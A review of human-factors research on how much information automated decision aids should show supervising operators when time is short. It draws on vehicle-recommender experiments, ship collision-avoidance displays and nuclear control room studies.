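Both Gegoff experiments allowed 60 seconds, and participants used about 15 to 20. The results therefore show how operators use each kind of information when they can take as long as they like, including the findings that combining additional information with a recommendation is beneficial and that the calculation prevents disuse of an unreliable aid. The confidence experiment allowed only 25 seconds, but participants still finished in about 11 on average.

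The spread of decision times gives a rough idea of what a 12-second limit would do. If participants' averages in the 2025 experiment followed a normal curve, about a third of those with no additional information were already averaging less than 12 seconds, compared with just over a quarter of those with the calculation and only one in forty of those with the comparison alone. Almost everyone using the plain bars would therefore have had to change how they worked to meet the limit. On these figures, it would be a mistake for a designer who can't fit the whole display on the screen to keep the bars and drop the symbols, even though the bars look simpler.

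The combined display passed a test with a 12-second limit in Tatasciore and Loft's experiment, but nobody has tested its parts separately under that limit. The expected-value account suggests that the calculation would be less effective at preventing disuse, because it can reassure people only if they have time to inspect it. The recommendation should be less affected by the time limit because it takes almost no time to read, but hurried operators may also accept it with less scrutiny.

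Operators can learn some information before they have to make a decision. *Transparent systems, opaque results* describes two experiments with Caskade, a decision aid that advised people how to steer a ship clear of another vessel. In earlier work, people had done better when they followed Caskade, but they often refused to turn left in front of the other ship because they had learned to turn right and pass behind it. The researchers then built this rule into Caskade's calculations and told participants about it in the instructions. Participants followed the advice substantially more often than in the earlier work, and they had nothing extra to read as the ships approached each other. The change to the calculations may have helped as much as the explanation, since people more easily accept advice that accounts for the rules they already follow.

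## Letting the operator or the system adjust the amount shown

Instructions given in advance take no time during a decision, but they cannot cover what is new about each proposal. A display can also save time by showing little at first and adding detail only when it is useful. In an invented example, an operator handles 100 missions, 40 of them hard. A fuller display takes three seconds to read and raises accuracy by ten percentage points on hard missions but not at all on easy ones. If it appears on every mission, the operator makes four more correct decisions and spends 300 seconds reading. Showing it only on the hard missions gives the same gain with 120 seconds of reading. But if it appears on 40 missions picked at random, only about 16 of them are hard, and the gain falls to one or two decisions.

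Either the operator or the system can choose the missions in which the graphs appear. Tatasciore, Bennett and colleagues call a display that the operator controls "adaptable". They hoped it would save time and also help operators catch more of the aid's mistakes, because people who ask for the graphs presumably expect them to be useful and so may study them more thoroughly than people who get them automatically. They also saw risks, since choosing takes mental effort and people may misjudge when they need help.

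### Two experiments with a choice of display

The researchers tested the idea with the vehicle task and a Recommender that was right on 80% of missions. In the first experiment, 73 students completed 150 missions. The computer set the transparency on 100 of them, half low and half high in random order, and the students chose it on the other 50. Each mission began with a six-second preview that showed the conditions on the map and the importance of each capability, but not the vehicles' scores or the Recommender's advice. Students rated the mission's difficulty from 1 to 10, selected a display if they had the choice, and then had up to 24 seconds to decide.

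The students selected high transparency on only 39% of missions, although the graphs appeared at once and did not clutter the screen. They chose it mainly for missions that looked hard, which they rated 5.5 for difficulty on average, compared with 3.9 for the rest. They selected it about equally often on high-stakes missions (40%) and low-stakes ones (37%).

In the second experiment, the researchers removed the preview, the difficulty ratings and the stakes, and gave 88 other students a separate block of 50 missions with each arrangement. In the block with a choice, the display started with low transparency, and students could click for more at any point in the 30 seconds allowed, which they did on 43% of missions. Students' habits varied widely in both experiments.

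| When students could choose | First experiment | Second experiment |
|---|---|---|
| Missions with high transparency | 39% | 43% |
| Students who never selected it | 12 of 73 | 21 of 88 |
| Students who always selected it | 4 of 73 | 12 of 88 |

Having a choice did not make students more accurate than a fixed display. In the first experiment, they accepted 91% of correct advice when they could choose, 92% with fixed high transparency and 88% with fixed low transparency. But they rejected no more of the wrong advice, and their sensitivity did not differ reliably across the three arrangements. They accepted more good advice largely because they agreed with the Recommender more often. The second experiment gave much the same result. In that experiment, students decided faster with fixed high transparency than with fixed low transparency, while their decision times with a choice did not differ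 reliably from either.

Students in the first experiment rated their workload higher after the block with a choice, although it had half as many missions as the other block. In the second experiment, students rated their workload after every mission, and the ratings did not differ reliably. Either the more precise measure or the design of the choice may explain the change. Students in the first experiment had to decide on the display before every mission, while those in the second could ignore the button and keep the simple version. A sensible default probably demands less of a busy operator than a required choice.

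Practice with the graphs seems to affect more than the hit rate. In the second experiment, among students doing their last block, those with fixed high transparency had moderately better sensitivity and made moderately faster decisions than those with fixed low transparency. Students doing their first block showed no such difference. The adaptable display had no reliable advantage over low transparency, even in the last block. Over a longer period, letting novices hide the graphs might slow their learning, because they would get less practice reading them.

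### Why the choice did not help

One likely reason is that students who see the graphs on every mission can already ignore them when a mission looks easy, so hiding the graphs behind a button saves little reading. A button should be more useful when detail takes time to load or covers something important. The researchers avoided both conditions because people in their pilot study were more reluctant to select high transparency than expected.

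Students may also have asked for the graphs on the wrong missions. In the second experiment, 63% of those who used high transparency at least once said they decided by how difficult the mission was, such as when the routes had several conditions or the capabilities were of similar importance. The advice can also be wrong on a mission that looks easy, such as the invented one with a single storm. If the Recommender misses the storm, the gap above the bar is a valuable clue, but a student who judges by difficulty has little reason to open the graph.

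Tatasciore, Bennett and colleagues suggest showing people an estimate of each mission's difficulty, perhaps based on their own past performance. An estimate of how likely the advice is to be wrong might be more useful, if the system can make one. In the experiment with 131 students, confidence labels made the students more cautious but no better at finding mistakes, though they did not have to decide whether to open a fuller display.

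The experiments cannot show how well students chose when to see the graphs. Students asked for them on missions they found hard, so lower accuracy with the graphs than without them would not mean that the graphs did harm. A selection rate of about 40% also does not prove that students asked too rarely.

Neither experiment put students under much time pressure. With a 12-second limit, reading unneeded detail would do more harm, which strengthens the case for a simple default. But deciding whether to ask for more detail would also take time, and two seconds spent on that decision would be a sixth of the limit.

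### Requesting information or stepping through it

Vered, Howe and colleagues (2020) got a more favourable result in *Demand-Driven Transparency for Monitoring Intelligent Agents* by comparing on-demand information with a less convenient alternative. Some participants requested information when they wanted it, while others had to step through all of it in a fixed order. According to Tatasciore, Bennett and colleagues, participants who could choose asked for high transparency on 68% of trials. They decided faster than the others, with similar accuracy, and trusted the agent more.

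An early report of this research, in the OZCHI workshop collection *Interaction Design for Explainable AI* (2018), describes a task in which 36 students used unmanned vehicles to watch over sites on land and at sea. An agent proposed two plans, and the students chose the better one or said that neither was suitable. They could open tabs showing the facts the agent had used, its inferences from them, and its predictions with their uncertainties.

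Students who opened the tabs as they liked were right 55% of the time, compared with 51% for the fixed order, a difference well within chance. They responded in about 15% less time and rated their trust at 4.04, compared with 3.66. The researchers also describe the system as much easier to use when students had a choice, but the usability ratings were nearly the same (2.23 and 2.13) and did not differ reliably.

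Unsurprisingly, people finish sooner when they don't have to open every tab. In the Australian experiments, by contrast, fixed high transparency put everything on the screen at once, and students could read as much of it as they wanted. The two sets of results are therefore compatible. Forcing people to go through information wastes time, but letting them reveal it with a button is no better than keeping it in view. The first conclusion is more useful for an operator with a few seconds, because an interface that requires several steps to reach the system's reasons may use up the whole time limit.

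Vered's participants may have asked for more information because they needed it more. The students in the early report got only about half their decisions right even with the explanations, whereas the vehicle task is easy enough that people can often do it without help.

### Letting the system choose

A system that chooses the level of detail spares operators the decision, but it needs to judge how much detail they need. Akash, McMahon and colleagues (2020), in *Human Trust-based Feedback Control*, built one that estimates trust and workload from the operator's behaviour. They tested it in an online game in which participants searched 15 buildings per mission as fast as possible. Before entering each building, participants chose light or heavy armour. Heavy armour slowed the search but prevented injury, which carried a 20-second penalty.

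| Time lost per building | No gunmen inside | Gunmen inside |
|---|---|---|
| Light armour | 3 seconds | 23 seconds |
| Heavy armour | 7 seconds | 7 seconds |

Half the buildings contained gunmen. A robot that was right 70% of the time advised participants which armour to wear. With low transparency, participants saw the robot's report and recommendation. Medium transparency added a bar showing how much danger the robot had detected. High transparency added seven thermal images from inside the building, which participants could judge for themselves.

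The penalties made it worth checking advice to wear light armour. A participant who followed that advice unchecked would lose 0.7 × 3 + 0.3 × 23 = 9 seconds on average, two more than by wearing heavy armour. A participant who knew the robot's reliability but could not check its advice would therefore do best to wear heavy armour in every building. One who used the images to judge every building correctly would lose only 5 seconds on average. But if looking at the images took more than two extra seconds per building, wearing heavy armour in every building would be faster.

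Akash and colleagues could not observe trust and workload directly, so they treated each as a hidden state that was either high or low. They used a partially observable Markov decision process, in which the system estimates the probability of each hidden state from what it can observe and chooses its next action accordingly. They fitted this model to the behaviour of 196 people who had used all three levels of transparency.

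The system estimated participants' trust and workload from whether they followed the advice and how long they took. In the model, people with high trust follow a recommendation about 98% of the time, and people with low trust reject it more than 99% of the time. Response times average 0.7 seconds when workload is low and 3.0 seconds when it is high. After each building, the system updates its estimates and predicts how each display would change trust and workload. In most situations, the thermal images were the display most likely to reduce high trust and to keep workload high. When workload was already high, the danger bar was more likely to reduce it than the recommendation alone, perhaps because a recommendation alone left participants unsure what to do.

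To choose among the displays, the system maximises a reward:

R = ζR_T + (1 − ζ)R_W

R_T is the expected time lost through the choice of armour, and R_W is the expected time spent deciding. Both are measured in negative seconds, so a higher reward means less time lost. The weight ζ, between 0 and 1, sets how much R_T counts relative to R_W. At 0.50 they count equally, and at 0.95 a second lost through the choice of armour counts 19 times as much as one spent deciding. The system also takes later buildings into account, giving each less weight than the one before.

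With equal weights, which match the participants' goal of finishing as soon as possible, the system never showed the thermal images and mostly used the danger bar. With ζ at 0.91 or 0.95, it showed the images to prevent uncritical acceptance when it estimated that the participant almost certainly trusted the robot.

Akash and colleagues then tested these three settings on 197 more people, who also completed missions with fixed displays. Participants chose armour best with fixed high transparency, but they also responded most slowly. The adaptive displays fell between fixed low and fixed high transparency on both measures. With ζ at 0.91, participants chose armour better than with fixed medium transparency but took longer. The system therefore let the researchers adjust the balance between speed and accuracy, but there is little sign that it improved both.

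The system's measure of workload is also questionable when time is short. A slow response may equally mean that an operator is overloaded or is checking the advice carefully. If the system weights speed heavily enough, it could remove detail from an operator who is using that detail well. A strict deadline would make response time an even less reliable sign of workload, since it forces everyone to answer quickly.

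Changing the display frequently may itself do harm. Akash and colleagues fitted their model to missions with a constant level of transparency, but the finished system sometimes switched rapidly between levels, which they acknowledge could affect trust and workload. Tatasciore, Bennett and colleagues suspect that their first experiment showed no gain in sensitivity partly because it mixed low and high transparency at random, and people may need a consistent display to learn to read it quickly.

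Changing the information shown may still help more than the unsuccessful warnings in *Calibrating Reliance on Automated Advice*, because a person who trusts the advice too readily can check it against thermal images.

### When to withhold detail

Margondai and Mouloua (2026), in *The Transparency Paradox in Explainable AI*, propose that a system should watch for signs that explanations are exhausting the user. Their theory concerns people's sense of control over their decisions, which grows or shrinks at a rate that depends on the amount of information, I:

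μ(I) = μ₀ − βI − γI²

Here μ₀ is the rate at which the sense of control grows without explanations, and β and γ determine how much information reduces that rate. Because of the squared term, each further piece of information reduces the rate more than the one before. Beyond some amount, the rate becomes negative, and users eventually disengage. People with more working memory can continue for longer. In the theory, the best policy is to explain only while users have mental resources to spare.

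Margondai and Mouloua supported the theory with computer simulations but did not test it on people. In the equation, extra information always adds to the burden, but in the vehicle task, adding the calculation to the bar graphs reduced the burden. A system that removed the calculation to help a struggling operator would probably have made the work harder. The work that information creates or saves is therefore a better guide to what a system should remove than the amount of information.

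### Summarising as much as the operator can handle

A system can also adjust how finely it summarises its information. Sanneman, Tucker and Shah (2023), in *An Information Bottleneck Characterization of the Understanding-Workload Tradeoff in Human-Centered Explainable AI*, borrow a method from information theory to find the best summary for a given level of complexity. It maximises

I(Y; Z) − βI(X; Z)

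X is the full detail, Z is the summary, and Y is whatever the reader needs to predict. I(Y; Z) measures how much the summary reveals about Y, and I(X; Z) measures how much of the original detail it keeps, both in bits. The number β (unrelated to the β in the previous equation) sets how heavily complexity is penalized. Raising β produces a coarser summary, which might suit an operator with less time.

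Suppose four squares on a map are worth 0.9, 0.7, −0.7 and −0.9 points, and a summary may use only two colours. If one colour marks the two good squares and the other marks the two bad ones, the reader can estimate each value as 0.8 or −0.8, with an average squared error of 0.01. If each colour instead marks one good square and its opposite, the best estimate is always zero and the error is 0.65. Both summaries keep one bit of detail, but only the first helps the reader tell good squares from bad ones. Sanneman and colleagues call the error "distortion".

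The experiment tested whether people's understanding falls as a summary's distortion rises, and whether their workload rises with its complexity. Participants saw summaries that divided a five-by-five grid into one to eight coloured regions. Some summaries grouped squares of similar value, while others grouped them by position, for instance into vertical strips, which were just as complex but showed the values less accurately. Participants ranked features by importance, drew the most rewarding path across the grid, and then rated their workload on the NASA-TLX scales.

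Among the 45 participants analysed, understanding was clearly worse when distortion was higher. On a grid with randomly scattered values, the correlation with distortion was −0.83 for the ranking and −0.68 for the path, and workload rose with complexity (correlation 0.53). On a grid with values that changed smoothly between squares, the correlations with distortion were similar, but the link between workload and complexity was weak (0.23) and could have been due to chance. When the researchers combined the grids and allowed for differences between individuals, they found reliable support for all these relationships.

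The results were weaker in a second experiment, where values depended on colours. Distortion still went with poorer rankings and complexity with higher workload in the combined analysis, but participants' paths were not reliably related to distortion. The summary of the colours' values appeared apart from the grid that participants had to cross, so they had to translate between the two, whereas the first experiment put the summary on the grid. An operator in a hurry has little time to do this, so the position of a summary may matter as much as its level of detail.

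With this method, a designer could set a limit on workload and look for the summary with the least distortion within it. But participants had no time limit and did not have to accept or reject advice. The method also measures how well people understand the values they receive, not whether they notice that the values are wrong. If the Recommender doesn't account for a storm, a summary with no distortion reproduces its mistaken travel time. A summary for supervisors would have to keep whatever details they need to check the aid, even if those details don't help predict the aid's scores.

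### One setting for everyone

People in the vehicle task also differed in how much they gained from the same display. In *The benefits of automation transparency are dependent on human attention control capacity*, only those with higher attention control became more accurate with greater transparency. An average can hide such a difference. For example, an average gain of four percentage points could mean that half the operators gained eight points and the other half gained nothing.

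This does not rule out a single setting. If high transparency helps some operators and leaves the others no less accurate, giving it to everyone is better than giving it to nobody. That may not hold when time is short, because people who cannot use the extra information may still spend time looking at it. In the attention study, Gegoff and her co-authors suggest that their finding could guide how operators are selected and trained, as well as how displays are designed. Training seems the natural first step because the students in the adaptable-display experiments improved so much with practice, though it may not help people with lower attention control catch up.

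Letting operators choose how much detail they see solves the problem only if the people who benefit from detail are the ones who ask for it. Research on a related choice, how much of a task to hand over to a machine, gives reason for doubt. In *Calibrating Adaptable Automation to Individuals*, Thropp, Oron-Gilad and colleagues (2018) first measured attention control in 303 students. When asked about an imaginary detection task, students with low scores wanted the computer to do 67.5% of the work on average, compared with 61.5% for those with high scores.

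In the first of two experiments, 36 of these students sorted short lines and tones from longer ones, choosing how much help to take from a machine that was right 90% of the time. In the second, the researchers assigned the level of automation. Participants performed better with an assigned level than when they chose their own. Thropp and colleagues concluded that the amount of control operators want may differ from the amount they need. Operators may also misjudge how much transparency they need.

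A trainer could instead test each operator with several displays and permanently assign the best one. The operator would not have to choose during a mission, and the display would stay consistent. But reliable testing would take a long time. If an operator is right about 85% of the time and completes 50 missions with each of two displays, the difference between the two scores has a standard error of about seven percentage points, larger than most of the gains in these experiments. Reducing the standard error to 2.5 points would take roughly 400 missions with each display. A test of attention control would be quicker, but a designer would first need to know how well it predicts which individuals benefit at the time limit they will face.

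## Supervising a ship's collision avoidance system

A navigator usually has minutes to avoid a collision, but has more to check than a student choosing between two vehicles. Suppose a ship's collision avoidance system proposes a 20-degree turn to starboard (right) because another ship is approaching from that side. The navigator needs to know whether the system has detected all nearby traffic, since a turn that avoids one ship may lead towards a fishing boat the radar missed.

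The navigator also has to check that the system is applying the right rule. Under the international collision regulations (COLREGs), one ship usually gives way while the other stands on, keeping its course and speed. When two motor vessels cross, the one with the other on its starboard side gives way. If the system misidentifies the type of encounter, it could turn the ship when the other crew expects it to hold its course. Even when the rule is right, the navigator has to check that there is room for the turn and that the ships will be a safe distance apart at their closest point of approach.

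A navigator can check more of this when there is more time. Two ships three nautical miles apart, heading straight for each other at 15 knots each, would meet in six minutes. They would get about 150 metres closer during ten seconds of reading. Two boats half a nautical mile apart at 30 knots each would meet in 30 seconds, so ten seconds of reading would take a third of the time. The navigator must decide before the vessels would meet, because a vessel needs time to turn. A supervisor may also be inattentive at first. *Time Budget for Merchant Ship Control Takeover Preliminary Results* (2025) describes how people's minds drift from a supervisory task that rarely needs their input.

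### Working out what supervisors need to know

Van de Merwe and colleagues derived their list of needs from how navigators avoid collisions today. For his thesis, *Agent Transparency and Human Performance in Supervisory Control*, they observed and interviewed 11 navigators on the job. They used goal-directed task analysis, which starts with a person's goals, then identifies the decisions each goal involves and the information each decision requires. To decide whether to give way, for example, a navigator needs to know the other ship's position and heading, and whether anything restricts its movement.

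*Teaming with automation in future maritime systems* (Van de Merwe, 2023) analyses how a navigator's task would change if a system steered and a person supervised. The researchers used material including the COLREGs, written procedures and case studies, and checked the results in workshops with experts. A navigator who is steering needs to know where the other ships are, but a supervisor also needs to know where the system has located them, because a difference between the two may be the only sign that the system's plan is wrong.

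This analysis led to the layered display described earlier, which five navigators helped refine. Van de Merwe warns that supervisors can overlook important information among the rest, and that transparency is of little use if they cannot take control.

### Better understanding, slower comprehension

To test the display, a navy-certified navigator created 70 traffic situations in a simulator. Two other navigators spent a day and a half reviewing them, classifying each encounter, judging which ship should give way, and rating the realism. In the complex situations, obstacles such as buoys or other vessels limited where the supervised ship could turn. But it was never in direct conflict with more than one ship at a time, and van de Merwe and colleagues left out bad weather and technical failures.

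In *The Influence of Agent Transparency and Complexity on Situation Awareness, Mental Workload* (2024), Van de Merwe, Mallam and colleagues asked 34 navigators to interpret what a collision avoidance system showed them in 16 traffic situations, some simple and some complex. The experiment used four levels of transparency, which differed in how much the navigators saw of the system's decisions, planned actions, reasoning and input data.

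Greater transparency improved the navigators' situation awareness without increasing their workload. However, when the display included the system's reasoning, they took longer to understand what the system had decided and was about to do.

Complex traffic reduced situation awareness, raised workload and slowed comprehension at every level of transparency, with one exception. Transparency cancelled the effect of complexity on the middle stage of situation awareness, which concerns understanding, so navigators could follow the system's reasoning even in difficult traffic. Tatasciore and Loft looked for a similar effect with time pressure and did not find it. However, navigators in the ship experiment had to look at the screen for longer to gain this understanding, so when the reasoning was displayed in complex traffic, both the traffic and the display slowed them down.

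For this reason, van de Merwe and colleagues urge developers to be careful when applying the principle to time-critical systems. The advice is sensible, but it extrapolates from their results, because they measured how long comprehension took and did not compare short deadlines with long ones.

Slower comprehension doesn't necessarily mean a slower decision. A navigator who isn't shown the system's reasoning might understand its plan in 10 seconds, then spend 15 seconds checking on the radar screen whether the plan is sound. With the reasoning displayed, the same navigator might take 14 seconds to understand the plan and 8 to check it, finishing three seconds sooner. But if only 12 seconds were available, the navigator would at least know what the ship was about to do with the simpler display, and would still be reading the more detailed one. The experiment doesn't show which display leads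 to better decisions, because participants interpreted the system's plans but did not have to accept or reject them.

A later simulator study gives weaker support for transparency. *Improving decision transparency in autonomous maritime collision avoidance* (Madsen, Brandsæter and colleagues, 2025) tested layers of labels, diagrams and simulations on nautical students and licensed navigators. The layers did not improve every stage of situation awareness. Participants preferred the layers that helped them anticipate what would happen next, but they tended to make passive decisions. If "passive" means letting the system carry on, a display that people like could make them slower to intervene.

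Veitch, Alsos and colleagues (2024) did restrict the time available to people supervising ships. In *Human factor influences on supervisory control of remotely operated and autonomous vessels*, they gave 32 gamers and navigators either 20 or 60 seconds to deal with a critical event. Each participant intervened twice, once after the automation had detected the problem and handed over control, and once when they had to detect it themselves. Participants performed worse when they had less time, when they supervised three vessels instead of one, and when they had no decision support system.

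So twenty seconds is short enough to do harm in this kind of task, and decision support is worth having. But Veitch and colleagues compared support with no support, so their study provides little evidence about how much of its reasoning a system should show. The separate effects of time and support also don't establish whether support makes up for having 40 fewer seconds.

### A confidence figure that changed little

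A confidence percentage takes far less time to read than a system's reasoning. In *When Transparency Fails*, Pharmer, Wickens and Clegg (2022) tested whether showing one could correct people's use of Caskade, the ship-steering aid described earlier. People had been rejecting much of its sound advice. The researchers made the percentage lower for more difficult encounters, hoping people would learn when to follow the aid. Ships passed at safer distances when people followed Caskade's advice, but showing the percentage did not affect how often they followed it or how safely they steered.

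The group published a fuller account in 2025, in *Transparent systems, opaque results*. The participants were 56 psychology students, half of whom saw the confidence figure. Of the 40 encounters, 32 called for a turn. An encounter was hard if turning left or right would lead to similar passing distances, and Caskade made most of its mistakes on these. The table covers the encounters that called for a turn, and the last column combines both groups of students.

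| Difficulty | Confidence shown | Advice actually correct | Advice followed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 75–80% | 9 of 9 | 81% |
| Medium | 70–74% | 8 of 11 | 73% |
| Hard | 65–69% | 7 of 12 | 64% |

Caskade's confidence figures were higher when it was more accurate, but they greatly understated how much its accuracy varied. It was always right on easy encounters and right little more than half the time on hard ones, yet its stated confidence never varied by more than 15 percentage points. A student who saw 78% on one encounter and 68% on the next had little reason to treat them differently. Students had clearly adjusted to the more widely spaced labels in the vehicle task (60% and 90%), so the Caskade experiment is a poor test of the effect accurate figures could have.

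Students with the figure followed 76% of Caskade's correct advice and 61% of its wrong advice, compared with about 75% and 51% for those without it. These differences could easily be due to chance, especially the second, because each student received only eight wrong recommendations. Neither group was very good at spotting wrong advice. Sensitivity (d′), calculated from the averages, is about 0.4 with the figure and 0.6 without it, compared with roughly 2 in the vehicle task.

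Caskade's advice appeared 16 seconds into each encounter, and students then had eight seconds to pause the simulation and choose a turn. The ships stopped moving during the pause, so the eight-second limit may have affected when students acted more than how long they could think. The researchers did not vary the limit.

Students followed the aid's advice less when a problem was hard, though the group had expected them to rely on it more. Feedback after each encounter had probably taught them that the aid was often wrong on hard problems. They had apparently learned from experience much of what the confidence figure was meant to show them.

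The researchers' earlier approach looked more promising. They had built the preference for right turns into Caskade and told students so in advance. Students then followed 61% of its correct advice to turn left, up from 48%, and 68% of its wrong advice, down from 85%. But the researchers concluded that ships had not passed at safer distances overall, perhaps because Caskade was only slightly better than people steering without help.

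### Why this manoeuvre and not another?

In the same paper, the researchers suggest that a simple comparison of passing distances might work better than a confidence figure. Jose, Madsen and colleagues developed a display that often provides such a comparison, described in *Why This Avoidance Maneuver?* (2026). It gives contrastive explanations, which tell the navigator why the system chose one manoeuvre over a particular alternative. People who ask for an explanation usually have an alternative in mind, and an answer that addresses it can leave out whatever the two options have in common.

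The system considers many combinations of course and speed. It scores each one on seven costs, which include the risk of collision, breaches of the COLREGs and departures from the planned course, and it proposes the option with the lowest total. To explain the choice, it finds the cost f for which

f(proposal) − f(alternative)

is furthest below zero. That is the respect in which the proposal most clearly beats the alternative. These invented scores show how the selection works with three of the costs.

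| Cost (lower is better) | Proposed right turn | Alternative left turn | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risk of collision | 2 | 7 | −5 |
| Breaches of the COLREGs | 0 | 3 | −3 |
| Departure from planned course | 5 | 2 | +3 |
| Total | 7 | 12 | −5 |

The system would pick the risk of collision and convert the scores into distances, because a score of 2 or 7 means nothing to a navigator. It would display something like "Right turn passes 500 metres from the ferry; left turn passes 150 metres." The real display showed two such comparisons, one with the ship's original route and one with an alternative that the researchers thought a seafarer was likely to consider. The system also simulated the next part of the voyage in five-second steps so that it could explain a manoeuvre before it was due to start.

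Four experienced officers tried the display in four simulated encounters, two with a single other vessel and two with several. They watched a video of each encounter and then accepted or declined the proposed manoeuvre. Afterwards they rated the explanations from 0 to 10. They found the explanations useful for understanding the system and liked having an alternative to compare, but were less sure that they had enough information to decide.

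The officers accepted 12 of the 16 proposals. Three of the four refusals came in an encounter with two oncoming vessels, where the officers wanted to contact the other ships and choose a manoeuvre that broke a COLREG rule. The officers could see from the explanation why the system had selected its own plan, but the system could not negotiate with the other ships. Jose and colleagues did not have officers judge the same proposals without explanations, so the study cannot show whether the explanations improved their decisions. The researchers acknowledge that some of the enthusiasm may have come from the novelty of the display.

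### Would one reason save time?

At four words a second, the sentence about the ferry takes just over three seconds to read. Sentences of the same length for all seven costs would take about 23 seconds, or 46 if the proposal were compared with two alternatives. Giving only one reason for each comparison cuts this to six or seven seconds, but it still adds reading to a map that already shows the planned track.

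The officers' comments fit this estimate. One paid little attention to the explanations in the first encounter because the track on the map was enough. Another thought explanations could shorten reaction times when several ships were involved. Overall, the officers' answers about reacting quickly suggested a higher workload. But they could pause and rewind the videos, so nobody measured whether they would have been faster or slower in practice.

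The saving can also make errors harder to catch. The method considers only criteria on which the proposal does better, so in the example the navigator would not learn that a left turn stays closer to the planned course. More seriously, the reason is based on the system's own traffic data. If the system has failed to detect a fishing boat, it may cite a reassuring distance from the ferry while steering towards the boat. The officers' encounters could not reveal this problem, because the simulated system always had the correct positions of the other vessels.

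The explanation also has to address the alternative the navigator is considering. An officer considering a smaller right turn gains little from a comparison with a left turn. Three of the four officers wanted to choose the alternative themselves, which would make the explanation more relevant but take extra time. One suggested that the system could offer a first comparison and let the supervisor change it. That seems the best compromise for a short deadline, since the navigator can use the comparison already on the screen and ask for another only if time allows.

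An explanation may add nothing when a navigator already agrees with the system. Jirak and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Operator Attitudes Toward AI-Supported Decision Making in Maritime Operations*, showed 66 seafarers and nautical students two traffic scenarios, first without an assistant and then with the assistant's decision and the importance it had given to speed and rudder. Respondents found the output easy to understand, but most said it had not changed what they intended to do. They had little reason to change, because the assistant was always right and their own assessments were generally right too. Some worried that junior officers would depend on such a system and never learn to judge traffic themselves.

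Jose and colleagues suggest providing explanations on request or only in certain situations. Zhang, Xu and Guedes Soares (2025), in *Review of Explainable Decision Support and Adaptive Human–Machine Interfaces for Automation Transparency*, propose a system that estimates the operator's state and adjusts what it explains and when. Asking for a reason takes relatively little of the available time when the ships are six minutes apart. With 20 seconds left, a better default would be to show the track and the detected traffic at all times, and add a single reason when the system proposes something a navigator would not expect, such as a left turn across another ship's bow.

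## Nuclear control rooms and aircraft cockpits: tests with trained operators

*Human Performance Benefits of The Automation Transparency Design Principle* (Skraaning and Jamieson, 2019) describes three experiments in which licensed nuclear operators had to act on what they saw, whereas the 34 navigators only had to interpret a ship's automated plans. The operators worked in crews on a full-scope simulator, which imitates an entire power plant, so their actions affected what happened next. Two of the experiments tested the transparency of the many small automatic devices in a plant, and the third tested the transparency of an automated agent that ran the whole plant.

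### Showing what individual components are doing

Jamieson and Skraaning (2018), in *Apostasy in Level of Automation Modelling*, list the kinds of automatic device that operators have to deal with:

- Interlocks block actions that would be dangerous in the current situation.
- Controllers regulate quantities such as temperature and pressure.
- Limitations keep the plant within its normal operating values.
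- Protections keep it within safety-critical values.
- Programs switch groups of components on or off in a fixed order.

Automatic controllers can hide a problem by compensating for it. For example, if a tank starts to leak, its controller might open the inlet valve from 40% to 70% to hold the water level steady. An operator who sees only the level can't detect the leak until the valve is fully open and the level starts to drop. If the screen also shows the controller opening the valve, the operator can investigate while the controller can still hold the level steady.

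In the first two experiments, the more transparent interface showed automatic activity next to the components on the screen. According to van de Merwe and colleagues, it also had separate displays for following controllers and programs in detail, and spoken messages about what the automation was doing. Crews using this interface responded faster to both minor and major upsets. They also detected more deviations, such as alarms, and achieved more of their goals, such as completing every step of a start-up sequence. Their workload, measured by how complex they rated their tasks, was lower.

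The effect on situation awareness depended on whether the messages gave the cause of a failure. In the first experiment, the messages told operators only which equipment had failed, and operators rated their awareness no higher than with the traditional interface. In the second, operators who also heard the cause rated their awareness higher than those who heard only what had failed or heard nothing. This fits the convoy experiment, in which a short reason reduced wrong acceptances. However, the operators rated themselves on SART, so hearing the cause may have improved their confidence more than their awareness.

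A spoken diagnosis could be particularly useful in an emergency, because operators can listen to it without looking away from the plant's instruments. But the experiments did not compare spoken and written versions of the same message.

### Showing automation that runs the whole plant

In the third experiment, in 2009, the agent carried out the start-up procedure itself. It took the plant from a cold start to 50% of reactor power and did basic monitoring while conditions were normal. The crew watched, and helped when a system failed. According to Jamieson and Skraaning, the operators had no experience with automation that actively controlled an entire plant.

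Johnsen (2011), in *Visualisering og grensesnitt*, reproduces slides by Jamieson that show the agent's displays. A circular overview divided the start-up into sectors, one for each part of the procedure. Another display showed the agent's status, its planned activities and the details of its current step, including alarms. If the agent met a problem, such as a fault in the steam that seals the turbine, it paused and held the plant in its current state. The crew then dealt with the problem and pressed "Continue".

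Without these displays, operators had to work out the state of the plant from its measurements. The table compares the effects of transparency at the two scales.

| Measure | Individual components (experiments 1 and 2) | Whole plant (experiment 3) |
|---|---|---|
| Response to upsets | Faster | No clear benefit |
| Detection of deviations | Better | Worse |
| Checking of system information | Not reported | Less |
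| Achievement of goals | Better | No difference |
| Workload | Lower | No difference |
| Situation awareness | Better only when messages explained failures | No difference |

Operators generally liked the plant-wide displays, which increased their trust in the automation. They thought the displays gave a good overview and helped them predict what would happen. They complained that the strategy was unclear when the agent paused, and they wanted more control. As in the IMPACT studies, users' opinions predicted performance poorly, but here operators liked a display that apparently made them worse at an important part of their job.

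### Why the plant-wide displays did not help

Where the information appeared probably explains part of the difference. Operators following the agent's progress on a separate screen are not looking at pumps and pressures, so they are likely to check less and miss more deviations. The component-level interface put much of its information where operators were already looking. But it also had some separate displays, and crews still benefited, so separation alone cannot explain the difference.

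What the displays showed may matter as much. Seeing a controller work unusually hard gives operators evidence about the plant, because something must be causing the extra effort, whereas a list of the agent's completed steps mainly shows what the agent has done. If the agent has not detected a deviation, its display looks normal, just as the Recommender's graph does when it leaves out a storm. An operator who trusts the agent more after seeing this orderly progress has less reason to check the instruments.

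Another possible explanation is that crews in the third experiment mostly watched. People who no longer operate a system may lose track of it and struggle to take over. But if the agent ran the plant both with and without the displays, as van de Merwe and colleagues describe, passivity alone could explain why the displays failed to help, but not why crews detected less with them.

Jamieson and Skraaning also searched the 2009 data for signs that operators had fallen "out of the loop". They looked for unusually poor situation awareness and performance, and used records from process experts who had pressed a button whenever a crew seemed to lose track. They found 17 probable cases, and 127 in which operators were in the loop. After experts examined those 17 more closely, Jamieson and Skraaning concluded that the expected decline in performance had not occurred. This counts against a general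 loss of engagement, but a search for outliers could miss a modest fall in detection across many crews.

The agent may also have taken too many actions for operators to follow. A start-up involves many systems at once, and operators who try to keep up with every action have less time for the plant itself. However, the operators' workload ratings did not rise. This may be because they stopped trying to follow the details, but nothing in the results specifically supports that explanation.

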